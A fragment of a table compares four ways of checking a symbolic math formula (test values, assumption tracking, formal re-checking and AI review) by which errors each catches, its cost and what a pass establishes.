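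| Chosen test values | Found if one value of a is negative | Found if one value of n is −1 and the program reports undefined results | Seconds of computing, plus the time to choose values | The formula is right at those values |
| Assumption tracking | Found if the square-root rule has its guard | Found if the integration rule has its guard | Little computing for a list of conditions, but developers must supply every guard | The formula holds under the listed conditions, if every rule supplied its guard |
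| Formal re-checking | Found, because the statement without it is false | Found for the area from c to 1, but missed for the area from 0 to 1 | The work of writing a formal statement and proof | The formal statement is true, but a person must compare it with the original problem |
| AI review | Found if the reviewer considers negative a | Found if the reviewer looks for zero denominators | From one model call to a long run with many | The reviewer found no fault, which is weaker evidence if it resembles the author |
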